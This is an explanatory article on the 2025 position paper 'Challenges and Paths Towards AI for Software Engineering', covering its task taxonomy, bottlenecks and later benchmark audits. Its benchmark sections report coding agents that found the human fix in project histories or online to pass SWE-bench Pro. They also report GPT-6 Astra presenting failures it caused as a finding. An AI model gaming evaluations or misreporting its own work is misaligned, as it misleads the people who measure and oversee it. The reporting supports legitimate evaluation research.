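# The 2025 paper "Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering" by Alex Gu, Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues

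## What the paper is and how it classifies software work

*Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* is a position paper, meaning that it argues for a view and reports no new experiment. Ten researchers posted it on the preprint server arXiv in March 2025. They argue that AI should be able to take over most routine software development, leaving people to decide what to build and how to settle hard trade-offs. In their view, the systems of early 2025 were far from doing so because they were best at code completion (finishing a line or function that a programmer has begun), and most of software engineering is other work. "Code completion is the easy part; the hard part is everything else," first author Alex Gu, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said in MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025).

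The senior author, Armando Solar-Lezama, heads the Computer Assisted Programming group at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) and works on program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a description of what they should do. Audrey Woods, in *The Reality & Potential of Program Synthesis with Professor Armando Solar-Lezama*, describes his graduate project, Sketch, in which programmers leave holes in their code and a synthesizer fills them. Eight of the paper's ten authors came from outside MIT: Naman Jain, Manish Shetty and Koushik Sen from Berkeley, Kevin Ellis and Wen-Ding Li from Cornell, Diyi Yang and Yijia Shao from Stanford, and Ziyang Li, who was about to join Johns Hopkins. Sascha Brodsky nevertheless calls the work "the MIT research" in IBM's *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?*

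The paper has several versions. The authors presented it at two workshops at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as *Tasks, Challenges, and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025). The version for the workshop on deep learning for code lists seven authors, and the version for VerifAI, a workshop on AI and verification, lists ten. In July the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published a seven-author version, without Shao, Yang and Ziyang Li, under a new title, *Position: Future Research and Challenges Remain Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025). Its abstract is more guarded. It omits the sentence about people concentrating on what to build, and the authors say only that full automation "is still a significant challenge".

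ICML required every position paper that year to include a section headed "Alternative Views" that answered at least one serious opposing position. The March text has no such section. Its closest equivalent is a page of limitations, where the authors grant that general techniques for improving language models' reasoning may apply directly to code. They do not discuss whether those techniques alone would be enough.

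A codebase is all the source code of one software project, and programmers usually keep it in a repository, which records every change. To change shared code, a programmer opens a pull request, a set of proposed edits that colleagues review before it joins the main copy. Unit tests are small programs that run one piece of the code on known inputs and check the result. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text, including code, to predict what comes next, so it can write code from a request in English. A coding agent is a language model that works in steps, reading files, running commands and editing code until it reports that the task is done. Researchers compare language models and agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

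### Three measures

Gu and colleagues grade a task on three measures. *Scope* is how much code the task changes: a function, a self-contained unit such as a class or a file, or a whole project. *Logical complexity* is how much algorithmic reasoning the task requires, rated low, medium or high. Writing documentation is low. Proving that a data structure fully meets its specification is usually medium, in their view, because the properties are often straightforward to write down once someone has found the right abstractions. Writing a very fast compiler and finding a way to attack code that its makers believe is secure are both high.

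Scope and logical complexity vary independently. A routine that sorts three to five numbers as fast as the processor allows is tiny, but AI researchers and expert programmers kept finding faster versions of it from 2023 to 2025. Changing a company's name throughout a large project takes almost no thought, even though it affects hundreds of files.

The remaining measure, "level of human intervention", is misleadingly named because the authors grade it by the AI's autonomy, so "high" means the least human involvement. At low autonomy, the programmer leads and the AI fills in small pieces. At medium autonomy, the two share the work. At high autonomy, the AI leads and consults the person only when it needs a decision. The authors mix these opposite scales in a sentence about benchmarks, writing that most have "no level of human intervention" and that a few have "low to medium autonomy". They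 placed most AI coding systems of early 2025 at low to medium autonomy.

Other researchers have since divided the scales more finely. *SWE-Journey* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, has five levels of change: none, one logical unit, one file, several files in the same module, and changes that cross components or alter a public interface. The first level covers questions about a codebase, which don't fit on a scale of code changed because answering them changes nothing, even if it takes reading half the project. *SWE-Journey* measures the context a task needs as a separate dimension. The last two levels divide the "project-level" category, which groups edits to three neighbouring files with a change to an interface that outside programs depend on, even though the interface change can break software the engineer has never seen.

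*Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), a research roadmap, adapts the numbered levels of car automation to describe autonomy in software work. Level 0 is typing into a plain text editor. At Level 1, a tool predicts the next few words of an edit, which the roadmap compares to cruise control. At Level 2, the tool turns a planned change into a complete block of code, much as a car at that level controls both steering and speed while the driver supervises constantly and stays responsible. Each level is defined by what the person hands over and what the tool returns. Gu and colleagues' low, medium and high levels of autonomy lack such a definite criterion. Jaime Díaz (2025) made the same criticism in a review within weeks of their paper's appearance, saying that it gives no clear metric or rationale for assigning an autonomy level, which weakens the measure in practice.

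### Six families of task

*Code generation*, writing new code from a description or a half-finished file, is one of the paper's six families of software work. The authors say it had taken up most of the field's benchmarks and a disproportionate share of models' training, and they spend much of the paper arguing for more attention to the other five.

*Code transformation* starts from code that already works. It includes refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), translation between programming languages, and optimisation for speed.

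*Testing and program analysis* covers finding and repairing faults. Meta's tool ACH, for example, uses a language model to plant bugs in code and then write unit tests that catch them. Engineers accepted 73% of its tests for Messenger and WhatsApp. However, testing misses many security holes. Google's Project Zero, a team that studies previously unknown vulnerabilities, found that nearly half of those in its recent reports were variants of earlier bugs. Preventing such variants requires understanding the whole class of bug as well as closing the path that an attacker used.

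*Maintenance* takes in documentation, the review of pull requests, finding one's way around a codebase and answering questions about it.

*Scaffolding and meta-code* will be the least familiar to outsiders. Scaffolding is work outside the code, such as setting up Google sign-in, that the software needs in order to run. Meta-code, such as configuration files and build scripts, supports a program without taking part in its main logic. The pieces are often small and logically simple, but they take specialised knowledge, and models made mistakes with them. The infrastructure company Terrateam found that models setting up a cluster of servers gave a single role permission both to fetch software images and to use a database, although good security practice keeps those permissions separate.

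*Formal verification* produces machine-checked proofs that a program satisfies a formal specification.

Later evidence on how people use coding agents suggests that Gu and colleagues were right to define software work so broadly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, sorts tasks under labels that include questions about a codebase, planning, bug fixing, build and release pipelines, environment configuration and the monitoring of running systems. Much of that is maintenance or meta-code in the 2025 scheme, although the scheme has no separate family for monitoring, and Gu and colleagues treat planning as a bottleneck rather than a task.

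### The scheme at work

Migrating an old business system from COBOL to Java, for example, can involve millions of lines of code, so the scope is a whole project. Logical complexity is mostly low and sometimes medium, because the algorithms already exist and the new code must produce the same results, such as the same interest calculations. Autonomy is medium at best, because someone who knows the business has to decide which oddities of the old program are errors and which ones customers have come to rely on.

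A refactoring that spreads through a project rates about the same on scope and complexity. Suppose a function returns a price as a bare number, and the team wants it to return an amount and its currency. Every piece of code that calls the function has to change, though each edit is trivial. The difficulty, as the authors note of refactoring in general, is keeping the repository consistent. With good tests, an AI could do this with high autonomy. If the aim is a cleaner design, autonomy falls back to medium, because tests can confirm that the program still works but not that the new design is better.

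Documentation is the easy case because it is mostly written function by function and its logical complexity is low. The authors think it needs little human intervention, which puts it at high autonomy. They want AI to keep it always up to date with the code, which human programmers neglect to do.

Pull-request review fits the scheme badly. The authors say it has low logical complexity and "can be automated relatively easily", but they also list checking whether the tests are robust, whether the change introduces bugs, and whether program invariants still hold as part of a reviewer's job. An invariant is a property that is true at a given point in a program whatever the input. In their passage on program analysis, the authors say that finding invariants is challenging because it requires abstract reasoning about many possible executions.

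The paper's own example shows how challenging this is, even for very simple code. Gu and colleagues write that x must be nonnegative after the line `int x = c * c;`, but this is false in Java. A Java `int` has 32 bits and wraps around when a result is too large, so if c is 46,341, x becomes −2,147,479,015. A reviewer who relied on that invariant would have let a bug through.

Code review gets a single grade, though it covers very different jobs. Reviewing a reworded comment is much easier than reviewing a change to data that several threads share. The authors handle program repair better by separating small bugs, which a model can often fix when given the error message, from bugs in a large repository, which may require new algorithms or edits across many files. They could similarly grade review according to the change being reviewed.

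### Nine bottlenecks

Gu and colleagues then discuss the challenges that stood in the way. They announce ten but list nine, each affecting several families of task, and suggest at least one research direction for each. Reinforcement learning and retrieval recur in these directions. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward, and in the form they have in mind, an automatic check such as a test suite decides the reward. Retrieval is a search for code or documentation relevant to a task, which the model then works from.

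| Bottleneck, as of early 2025 | Proposed direction |
|---|---|
| Evaluation: narrow benchmarks, which models may have met in training | Better data, through automatic methods and a community effort |
| Tool use: little skill in choosing and running debuggers or analysers | Reinforcement learning with real tools; program analysis alongside the model |
| Human–AI collaboration: vague requests, poor control over the result | Data from real use; training to ask questions and express uncertainty; interfaces that ease supervision |
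| Long-horizon planning: weak abstractions, repeated code | Reinforcement learning in real codebases; AI inside development pipelines |
| Large scope and long contexts: too much code to take in at once | Retrieval by what code does; agents that navigate the codebase; AI inside development pipelines |
| Semantic understanding: no overall grasp of how a codebase works | Training data with annotations on program structure and behaviour |
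| Rare languages and specialised libraries | Further training on the codebase at hand; a growing store of examples |
| Changing versions of libraries | The same adaptation, with a cheap learned add-on for each version |
| High logical complexity: few examples and little feedback | Reinforcement learning on harder problems with automatic rewards |

Some of these pairings are loose. The proposed remedy for poor evaluation is data collection, but most of that section is about data for training models, and the authors say little about how to score a quality like readability. They also don't rank the nine challenges. MIT News quotes Rob Wile of NBC News, who located the main obstacles in "code at scale, or with more complex logic". His remark covers scope and logical complexity but leaves out the problem of working with people.

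### Reception and stated limits

In April 2025 Qeios, a preprint archive with open peer review, posted the paper and two reviews. Ferit Kılıçkaya (2025), in the more favourable review, recommended acceptance with minor revisions and asked for more on developers' trust in AI. Kılıçkaya also praised the taxonomy for highlighting areas such as requirements engineering and bug triage, but neither is among the six families, so it is hard to give this praise much weight. Díaz was more critical. Besides the vague autonomy levels, Díaz objected that the authors never explain how they selected the literature, don't show which of their many references matter most, and don't sufficiently discuss the feasibility of many proposals. Díaz still thought the three measures could help shape future evaluations.

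MIT also quotes Baptiste Rozière of Mistral AI, who praised the paper's "clear overview" of the field, and presents Rozière as uninvolved. Rozière is not an author of the paper, but Gu and colleagues thank Rozière in the acknowledgements for feedback on the draft, and Gu's homepage lists Gu and Rozière as co-authors of an earlier benchmark.

The authors concede part of Díaz's point about feasibility. They call their proposals speculative and say that many lack strong and concrete evidence. They also warn that, as a mainly academic group, they "may not know the details of cutting-edge methods" at the frontier companies. This is a handicap for a research agenda. Reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, which they recommend for two of the nine bottlenecks, had already brought OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 success on algorithmic programming problems, and outsiders could not know how much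 further the companies had taken it. The authors also expected that someone reading the paper a few months later might find several of its challenges partly or entirely solved.

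## Measuring what coding systems can do

Evaluation is the first of the nine bottlenecks, and it affects how progress on the others is judged. When Gu and colleagues wrote, the usual benchmark for coding agents was SWE-bench, released in 2023. Its makers built it from bug reports and feature requests (called "issues") that people file on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code.

### How SWE-bench scores a change

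Each problem began as an issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A programmer had already resolved it with a pull request, so there is a human fix to compare against, along with the tests that came with it. An evaluation goes like this:

1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It doesn't see the tests.
2. The model investigates and edits the code. Its output is a patch, a list of lines to remove and lines to add.
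3. The grading program applies the patch and runs the tests for the fix, which fail on the old code and should pass on code that resolves the issue.
4. The grading program also runs regression tests. These passed before the change, and a failure now means that the patch broke something else.
5. The model gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

The score is the share of problems solved. Nobody reads the patch, so an ugly repair counts for as much as a clean one.

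Many of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair, as OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Some tests rejected correct fixes. Some issue texts were ambiguous, and the tests accepted only one reading. Other tests passed or failed depending on the computer's setup. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers reviewing each, and kept 500. It released these in August 2024 with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, and scores on the subset became a standard figure in announcements of new models.

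### Three complaints and the proposed data

Gu and colleagues objected that most benchmarks tested code generation and hardly any tested whether a model could answer questions about a codebase. A few covered other work, such as RefactorBench for refactoring and EvalPerf for the speed of generated code, but only in limited settings. Gu and colleagues also criticized scoring only the end result, because a researcher can't tell from a failed test whether the agent searched the wrong file, misread an error message or wrote a bad repair.

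MIT's article on the paper puts the size of a SWE-bench task at "only a few hundred lines of code", but in a sample that the research organisation METR later examined, the human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average.

Another complaint is contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or solutions in a model's training data. Earlier studies found that models did worse on newer problems, which suggests that some of the older ones were in their training data. Gu and colleagues list three ways this can happen. The benchmark may be on GitHub, where developers gather training data. Artificial training problems may duplicate test problems, because there are only so many simple interview-style exercises. And developers may tune a model until it does well on a particular test. Contamination in code is hard to detect because two programs can do the same thing and look different. Gu and colleagues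 approve of the Konwinski Prize, a benchmark that uses only new GitHub issues.

Their remaining complaint was about construct validity, which is how closely a measurement tracks what it is meant to measure. They thought SWE-bench came close, but users had not seen improvements as large as the gains in scores. Unit tests cannot easily check whether code is clean, an interface is well designed or an exchange with the user is productive.

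To measure coding systems better, Gu and his colleagues wanted much better records of how people develop software. A public repository mostly preserves finished changes. Google's internal logs also capture failed builds, copied and pasted code, reviewers' comments and the edits that answered them. Meta and GitHub track what becomes of their AI assistants' suggestions. With a full history of a codebase, a researcher could see which suggestions programmers kept over time, which is closer to what matters to a project than the result of a test run on the day of the change.

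Gu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting detailed logs of programmers' edits "raises critical privacy and intellectual property concerns", but they do not elaborate. Such logs show how an employee works and contain the employer's code. A company that sells a coding tool already has a way to gather them from its users. An open academic project would need consent from programmers and probably from their employers, so these concerns are a bigger obstacle for the community effort that the authors favour.

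Gu and his colleagues also wanted data for neglected tasks. To train or test a model on refactoring, for instance, researchers need a repository before and after the change, ideally with a description of what changed. Such examples are hard to extract from GitHub automatically because many projects have messy histories, and a single release can combine a refactoring with a dozen new features. Gu and his colleagues hoped a large community would assemble the examples.

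Gu and colleagues also proposed collecting more of the vague requests that people make in practice. Copilot Arena and WebDev Arena already asked users to choose between models' answers, but Gu and colleagues warned that such votes are noisy and don't suit long, interactive tasks. They suggested plug-ins for programmers' existing tools instead. MIT's article also calls for shared evaluation suites that would measure the quality of refactoring, how long bug fixes last and whether migrated code is correct. Unlike SWE-bench, a test of how long fixes last would require waiting to see whether the bugs came back.

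### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the problems. It selected the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

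The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Press summaries of such a figure can easily turn it into a claim about the whole benchmark, so the conversion is worth doing:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited | Problems | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests too wide: they check behaviour the description omits | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
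| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

So the audit found about 82 bad problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The true number could be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. o3 solved those reliably, so few of them can have tests that reject every reasonable answer, but some may have tests that accept bad ones. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. It now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

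One of the 82 comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, a programmer's notes on what kind of value a variable should hold. For a parameter written as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show that `a` was a string.

The programmer who fixed this wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`. The name doesn't appear in the issue, but the test file begins by importing `get_annotation` from pyreverse's code. If a model solves the problem with a function called `read_type_hint`, or by adding the logic to an existing function, Python stops with an error at the import line before running any of the tests. Any solution without a function named `get_annotation` therefore fails, even if it produces the correct diagram.

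Tests can also be too broad, checking behavior that the task description doesn't mention. In a problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the human-written pull request fixed three separate issues in one function, but the task description covers only the last. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

If a model solved every sound problem and none of the 82 flawed ones, it would score 83.6%. The record of 80.9% was already close to that. But GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that Django added this parameter in about version 4.1. The model had evidently learned about the later release in training.

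OpenAI then searched for contamination systematically. For every problem in the benchmark, it used GPT-5 to probe its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns, with GPT-5 adapting its approach to each answer. All three models reproduced material from some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact fix for a Django login problem after a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced, word for word, a programmer's comment from code that a fix had removed. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and the corrected line of code when given only the task's ID number.

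GPT-5 had the correct answers while it asked the questions, and could have given them away. OpenAI used a separate model to check for this and reviewed the published examples by hand. It did not publish a contamination rate, so nobody can subtract the effect from a model's score. The audit supports the paper's complaint about contamination. It also shows that unfair tests make memory more valuable, which the paper had not described. A model that remembers `edit_only` from the Django release notes passes a test that an equally capable model fails if it has never seen them.

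OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It advised benchmark makers to protect published tasks with passwords and to have experts write new ones in private. This advice is hard to reconcile with the shared, community-built suites that Gu and colleagues hope for, because tasks shared on the open web may end up in training data. But secrecy also makes benchmarks harder for outsiders to check. Outsiders could find the faults in SWE-bench because they could read its problems.

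### What maintainers thought of the patches

Code can also pass the tests even though a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, would reject it. In a March 2026 study, METR measured how often this happens. It recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and marked each as acceptable or in need of changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch.

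Maintainers differ in what they will accept, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches. All 47 had previously been merged into their projects, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. METR scored models relative to that 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

Even on this more forgiving scale, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concluded that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

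Maintainers refused some patches because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which is what Gu and colleagues had in mind when they wrote that tests do not measure whether code is clean. They refused others for the more basic reason that the patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other parts of the program, although the test suite is meant to catch both. The tests missed faults in behaviour as well as in style, so the paper's criticism was, if anything, too mild.

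The models had one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their patches after review. METR says better prompting might remove many of the faults and does not claim to have found a fixed limit on what the models can do. The conditions were also artificial, because the issues were old and the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. The maintainers might also have recognised some of the human patches. However, METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

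METR also found that maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. It rightly calls this weak evidence. When it counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

One METR result suggests a much lower rate of flawed tests than OpenAI's audit, but the two measured different things. METR gave the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they judged that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. Many of the failing patches may have been wrong, so this result doesn't show how often the tests could reject a correct answer. OpenAI checked for that possibility, but only in problems that had repeatedly defeated a strong model. With 27 issues from three projects, METR's figure is also too rough to settle how common the flaw is.

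### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. OpenAI had found some contamination there too, but it was rarer, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

The recommendation lasted less than five months. Models' best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited the benchmark again, publishing the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then ran each flagged task's tests and read the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement, counting 200 tasks (27.4% of the total) as broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each suspicious task and counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI summarises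 the share as about 30%.

Two of the four kinds of flaw were familiar: tests that accept only one implementation, and descriptions that omit something the tests require. The third was misleading descriptions. The fourth was tests that check too little. These let incomplete work pass, so they raise scores, while the other flaws mostly lower them.

The pass rate shows that a model can pass some of the broken tasks. A score of 80.3% is 587 tasks, but by the lower count only 531 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests account for some of these passes but not all, because the agents put only about 30 tasks in that category. For the rest, the model may have guessed what the tests required, remembered it, or found the answer during the test.

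*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes agents that searched a project's recorded history for the human fix or looked for the corrected code online. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that stronger models might find other ways to cheat. The ranking site Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after it caught models copying from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. This problem is different from contamination, and new test questions alone would not fix it.

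CAIS also found that scores depend heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5.4 solved 50.5% of the tasks when it could only type commands into a terminal, and 54.7% inside OpenAI's Codex. The much smaller GPT-5.4 nano went from 37.4% to 52.1%, so with Codex it beat the larger model working in a bare terminal. Differences between companies' published scores therefore partly reflect their tools.

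OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. It named no replacement but asked for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, because pull requests and their tests were made for people who could talk to one another. Benchmarks other than SWE-bench have problems too. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI announced verdicts on four of them in October, judging three flawed and one sound. Another four did not come with enough information to judge.

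### Grading real work by hand

In October 2026, Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and experiment design. Only part of this is software engineering, so the results provide little direct evidence of a model's skill with a large codebase. They are more useful for checking whether benchmark scores predict performance at work.

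Each model received about as much background as a new employee and had one attempt without help. Graders marked the results against the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier requirements, and an employer would have sent back the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models.

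In November Epoch tested six models again, including newer versions of the two leaders. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer would accept.

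A combined score can also hide models' different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software. This supports Gu and colleagues' call to test abilities separately.

Hand grading takes far more labour than running a test suite, and Epoch's small collection of tasks reflects one employer's needs. The collection also changes as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

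## Working in large, unfamiliar and changing codebases

Programmers who join a company mostly work in code that other people wrote, often far more than they could read. AI systems have the same problem, and five of the bottlenecks that Gu and colleagues describe are part of it: long-horizon planning, scale, semantic understanding, rare languages and libraries, and changing versions. A sixth, tool use, is related because programmers rely on tools to navigate code they haven't read.

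### Planning for features nobody has requested

Gu and colleagues illustrate planning with a restaurant's database. The owner wants to track customers, reservations, a rewards programme and the stock of ingredients. A table for customers and another for reservations are obvious choices. Reviews are harder, because the designer could give them their own table or add a rating and a review to each customer's row.

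Extra columns in the customer table are simpler than a separate reviews table, and either design would pass the first year's tests, when each customer leaves only one review. But if the owner wants a review after every visit a year later, a customer's row has room for only one. The team must then create a reviews table, copy the old reviews into it and change all the code that reads or writes a rating. If reviews had been in a separate table from the start, each visit would just have added a row.

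The designer also chooses indexes, which let the database find rows without scanning a whole table. Each index takes up memory, and the database has to update it when the data change, so the right choice depends on which searches the restaurant will run most.

Gu and colleagues believed that the models of early 2025 could not plan at this level. They cite research in which models duplicated code instead of calling existing functions. They partly blame training, because a model rewarded for passing tests gets the same reward for clumsy code as for good code.

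Besides changes to training, Gu and colleagues proposed putting AI into the automated pipelines that build, test and release software. An AI reviewer could flag security holes and poor structure before a person looked at the change. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, a Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to the company's code, and a retrospective analysis found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But a reviewer looking for bugs could easily approve the restaurant's one-review-per-customer design, because that design isn't a bug.

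### Finding the right code

Google has repositories with more than a billion lines of code, far more than a model can take in at once. The usual answer in early 2025 was retrieval, which works in four steps:

1. **Index.** A program splits the codebase into pieces, such as files or functions, and stores a searchable record of each.
2. **Query.** The system turns the task, such as a bug report, into a search.
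3. **Fetch.** The search program ranks the pieces and returns the best few.
4. **Generate.** The model writes code with those pieces in front of it.

A common ranking method, BM25, scores each piece of code by the words it shares with the query, giving more credit for rare words. Gu and colleagues show it failing on a bug in chart.js, a charting library. The top results for the bug report included `scale.radialLinear.js` and `scale.linearbase.js`, which handle a chart's scales, but the fix belonged in `element.bar.js` and `controller.bar.js`, which handle its bars.

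Matching on words is even less reliable when the useful code does the same job under other names. These two Python functions both add up a list of numbers:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        result += p
    return result

def combine(xs):
    return reduce(lambda a, b: a + b, xs, 0)
```

The two pieces of code share almost no words, so a search based on one would probably miss the other. Solar-Lezama told MIT that standard retrieval is "very easily fooled" by code that looks different but does the same thing. A search can just as easily match code that looks similar but behaves differently. For example, changing `+=` to `*=` in `total` leaves the text nearly identical but makes the function return 0 for every list.

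Many retrieval systems compare embeddings instead of words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and a search program treats pieces with similar numbers as related. Gu and colleagues wrote that code embeddings still mostly reflected how code looked. They wanted developers to train embedding models to place programs that do the same thing close together. `total` and `combine` should then be neighbours, and the version with `*=` should be far from both. Developers could find training pairs by running many functions on the same inputs and comparing the results.

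A model can retrieve relevant context and still write incorrect code. In one case the paper cites, a model had to complete a test named `test_case_convert_camel_to_snake`. It had relevant context and reasonably guessed that the function under test was `convert_camel_to_snake`, but the rest of the codebase called it `camel_to_snake`. Gu and colleagues thought models needed direct training in using what they retrieve, because adapting someone else's code is a different skill from writing new code.

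They also proposed doing without the index. An agent can list the files in a folder, search them for a word with the command `grep`, jump to a function's definition and find every place that calls it. In the chart.js case, an agent could open the scale files, see that they don't draw bars and search again. This approach also avoids rebuilding an index whenever the code changes.

Coding agents now work this way. They haven't solved the problem of finding code by what it does, because `grep` matches words more crudely than BM25. Instead, they read the results and search again, which takes time and fills part of the model's context window.

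### Knowing how the parts fit together

Understanding a codebase takes more than finding a function. According to Gu and colleagues, an engineer who has to speed up a slow database query must first know where all the parts of the query's algorithm are, then work out whether the delay comes from the algorithm or its implementation, and finally fit a faster version into the program without breaking anything that depends on the old one. They call this knowledge semantic understanding and compare it to a world model of the code.

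Gu, Solar-Lezama and colleagues give several reasons why models lacked an understanding of large codebases. These codebases have intricate connections and custom algorithms that may appear nowhere in the training data. Training also concentrated on writing code, which didn't carry over well to understanding it. In an earlier study by Gu and others, extra training on pairs of descriptions and programs made models much better at generating code but no better at understanding it or predicting what it would do. Brodsky reported that models also kept no state between prompts, so they had no record of how a codebase had changed.

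As a remedy, Gu and colleagues proposed training models on code annotated with the results of program analysis. Models usually learn from code as plain text, but programming tools can add facts that aren't explicit in the text. For `total`, a tool could record that `result` is 0, then 3, then 8 when the prices are 3 and 5. Another could add that after each pass `result` equals the sum of the prices so far. Other annotations might cover memory use, the type of each variable or the functions that call this one. A model trained on enough annotated code should learn to predict both what code does and what it looks like. Researchers had already improved models by including records of program runs in the training data, but Gu and colleagues still considered a general understanding of code an open problem.

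Developers can also generate such data by having a model write many programs, using a tool to detect their invariants, and keeping only the programs with interesting invariants. Most artificial data of this kind consisted of single functions, but Gu and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to combining functions into artificial repositories.

### Rare languages, private libraries and new versions

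Models are trained on much more Python than less common languages such as D. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the 2025-era model Qwen 2.5 Coder Instruct (32B) scored 83% in Python but only 27% on the same problems translated into D. The algorithms were no harder in D, so most of the gap must come from the language.

Models often filled gaps in their knowledge with something familiar. In Hazel, a small research language, they used syntax from the similar but better-known languages OCaml and Elm. In another of the paper's examples, a model using Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, correctly identified that it needed Dirichlet's theorem on prime numbers but called it `infinitelyManyPrimes_arithmeticSequence`. The real name is `forall_exists_prime_gt_and_eq_mod`, which a model is unlikely to guess if it has rarely seen it. Private libraries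 cause the same kind of error, because a company's internal functions may not appear in any public code.

New versions are a related difficulty. Lean 4 is largely incompatible with Lean 3, and Gu and colleagues suspected that most models had trained on much more of the older version. When they asked OpenAI's o3-mini for a proof in Lean 4, it wrote Lean 3 syntax. The difference can be small:

| Lean 3 | Lean 4 |
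|---|---|
| `begin rw ih, ring end` | `by rw [ih]; ring` |

To avoid this, a model has to work out which version a project uses and stick to it. The version may be in a configuration file, but sometimes the only clue is how the existing code calls the library. Claude 3.7 failed at this when a user of the web framework Next.js reported the error "NextRouter was not mounted". It tried several repairs but missed that the project needed to import `useRouter` from `next/navigation` instead of `next/router`.

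Some outdated code runs without errors. Gu and colleagues cite research in which models ignored the security features of newer Java versions and used older, insecure methods to generate random numbers.

Gu and colleagues propose test-time training as one remedy. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while people use it. In test-time training, a developer updates these weights by training the model further on a narrow set of examples, such as one company's codebase. Because there may be few examples, the researchers suggest generating more, filtering them with a compiler and adding records of the model's earlier attempts, including failures. The main risk is that the model loses some general programming knowledge as it learns the new material. The researchers also propose keeping useful code and documentation in a growing store that the model can search.

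Another option, prompt tuning, needs fewer computing resources. A language model turns each piece of its input into a list of numbers, called a vector. In prompt tuning, a developer puts extra vectors in front of the input and adjusts only those, without changing the model's weights. With 20 vectors of 5,000 numbers each, the developer adjusts 100,000 numbers, compared with about 32 billion weights in the Qwen model. A team could train one set of vectors for each version of a library and load the set a project needs. A related method, prefix tuning, adds learned vectors at every layer of the model.

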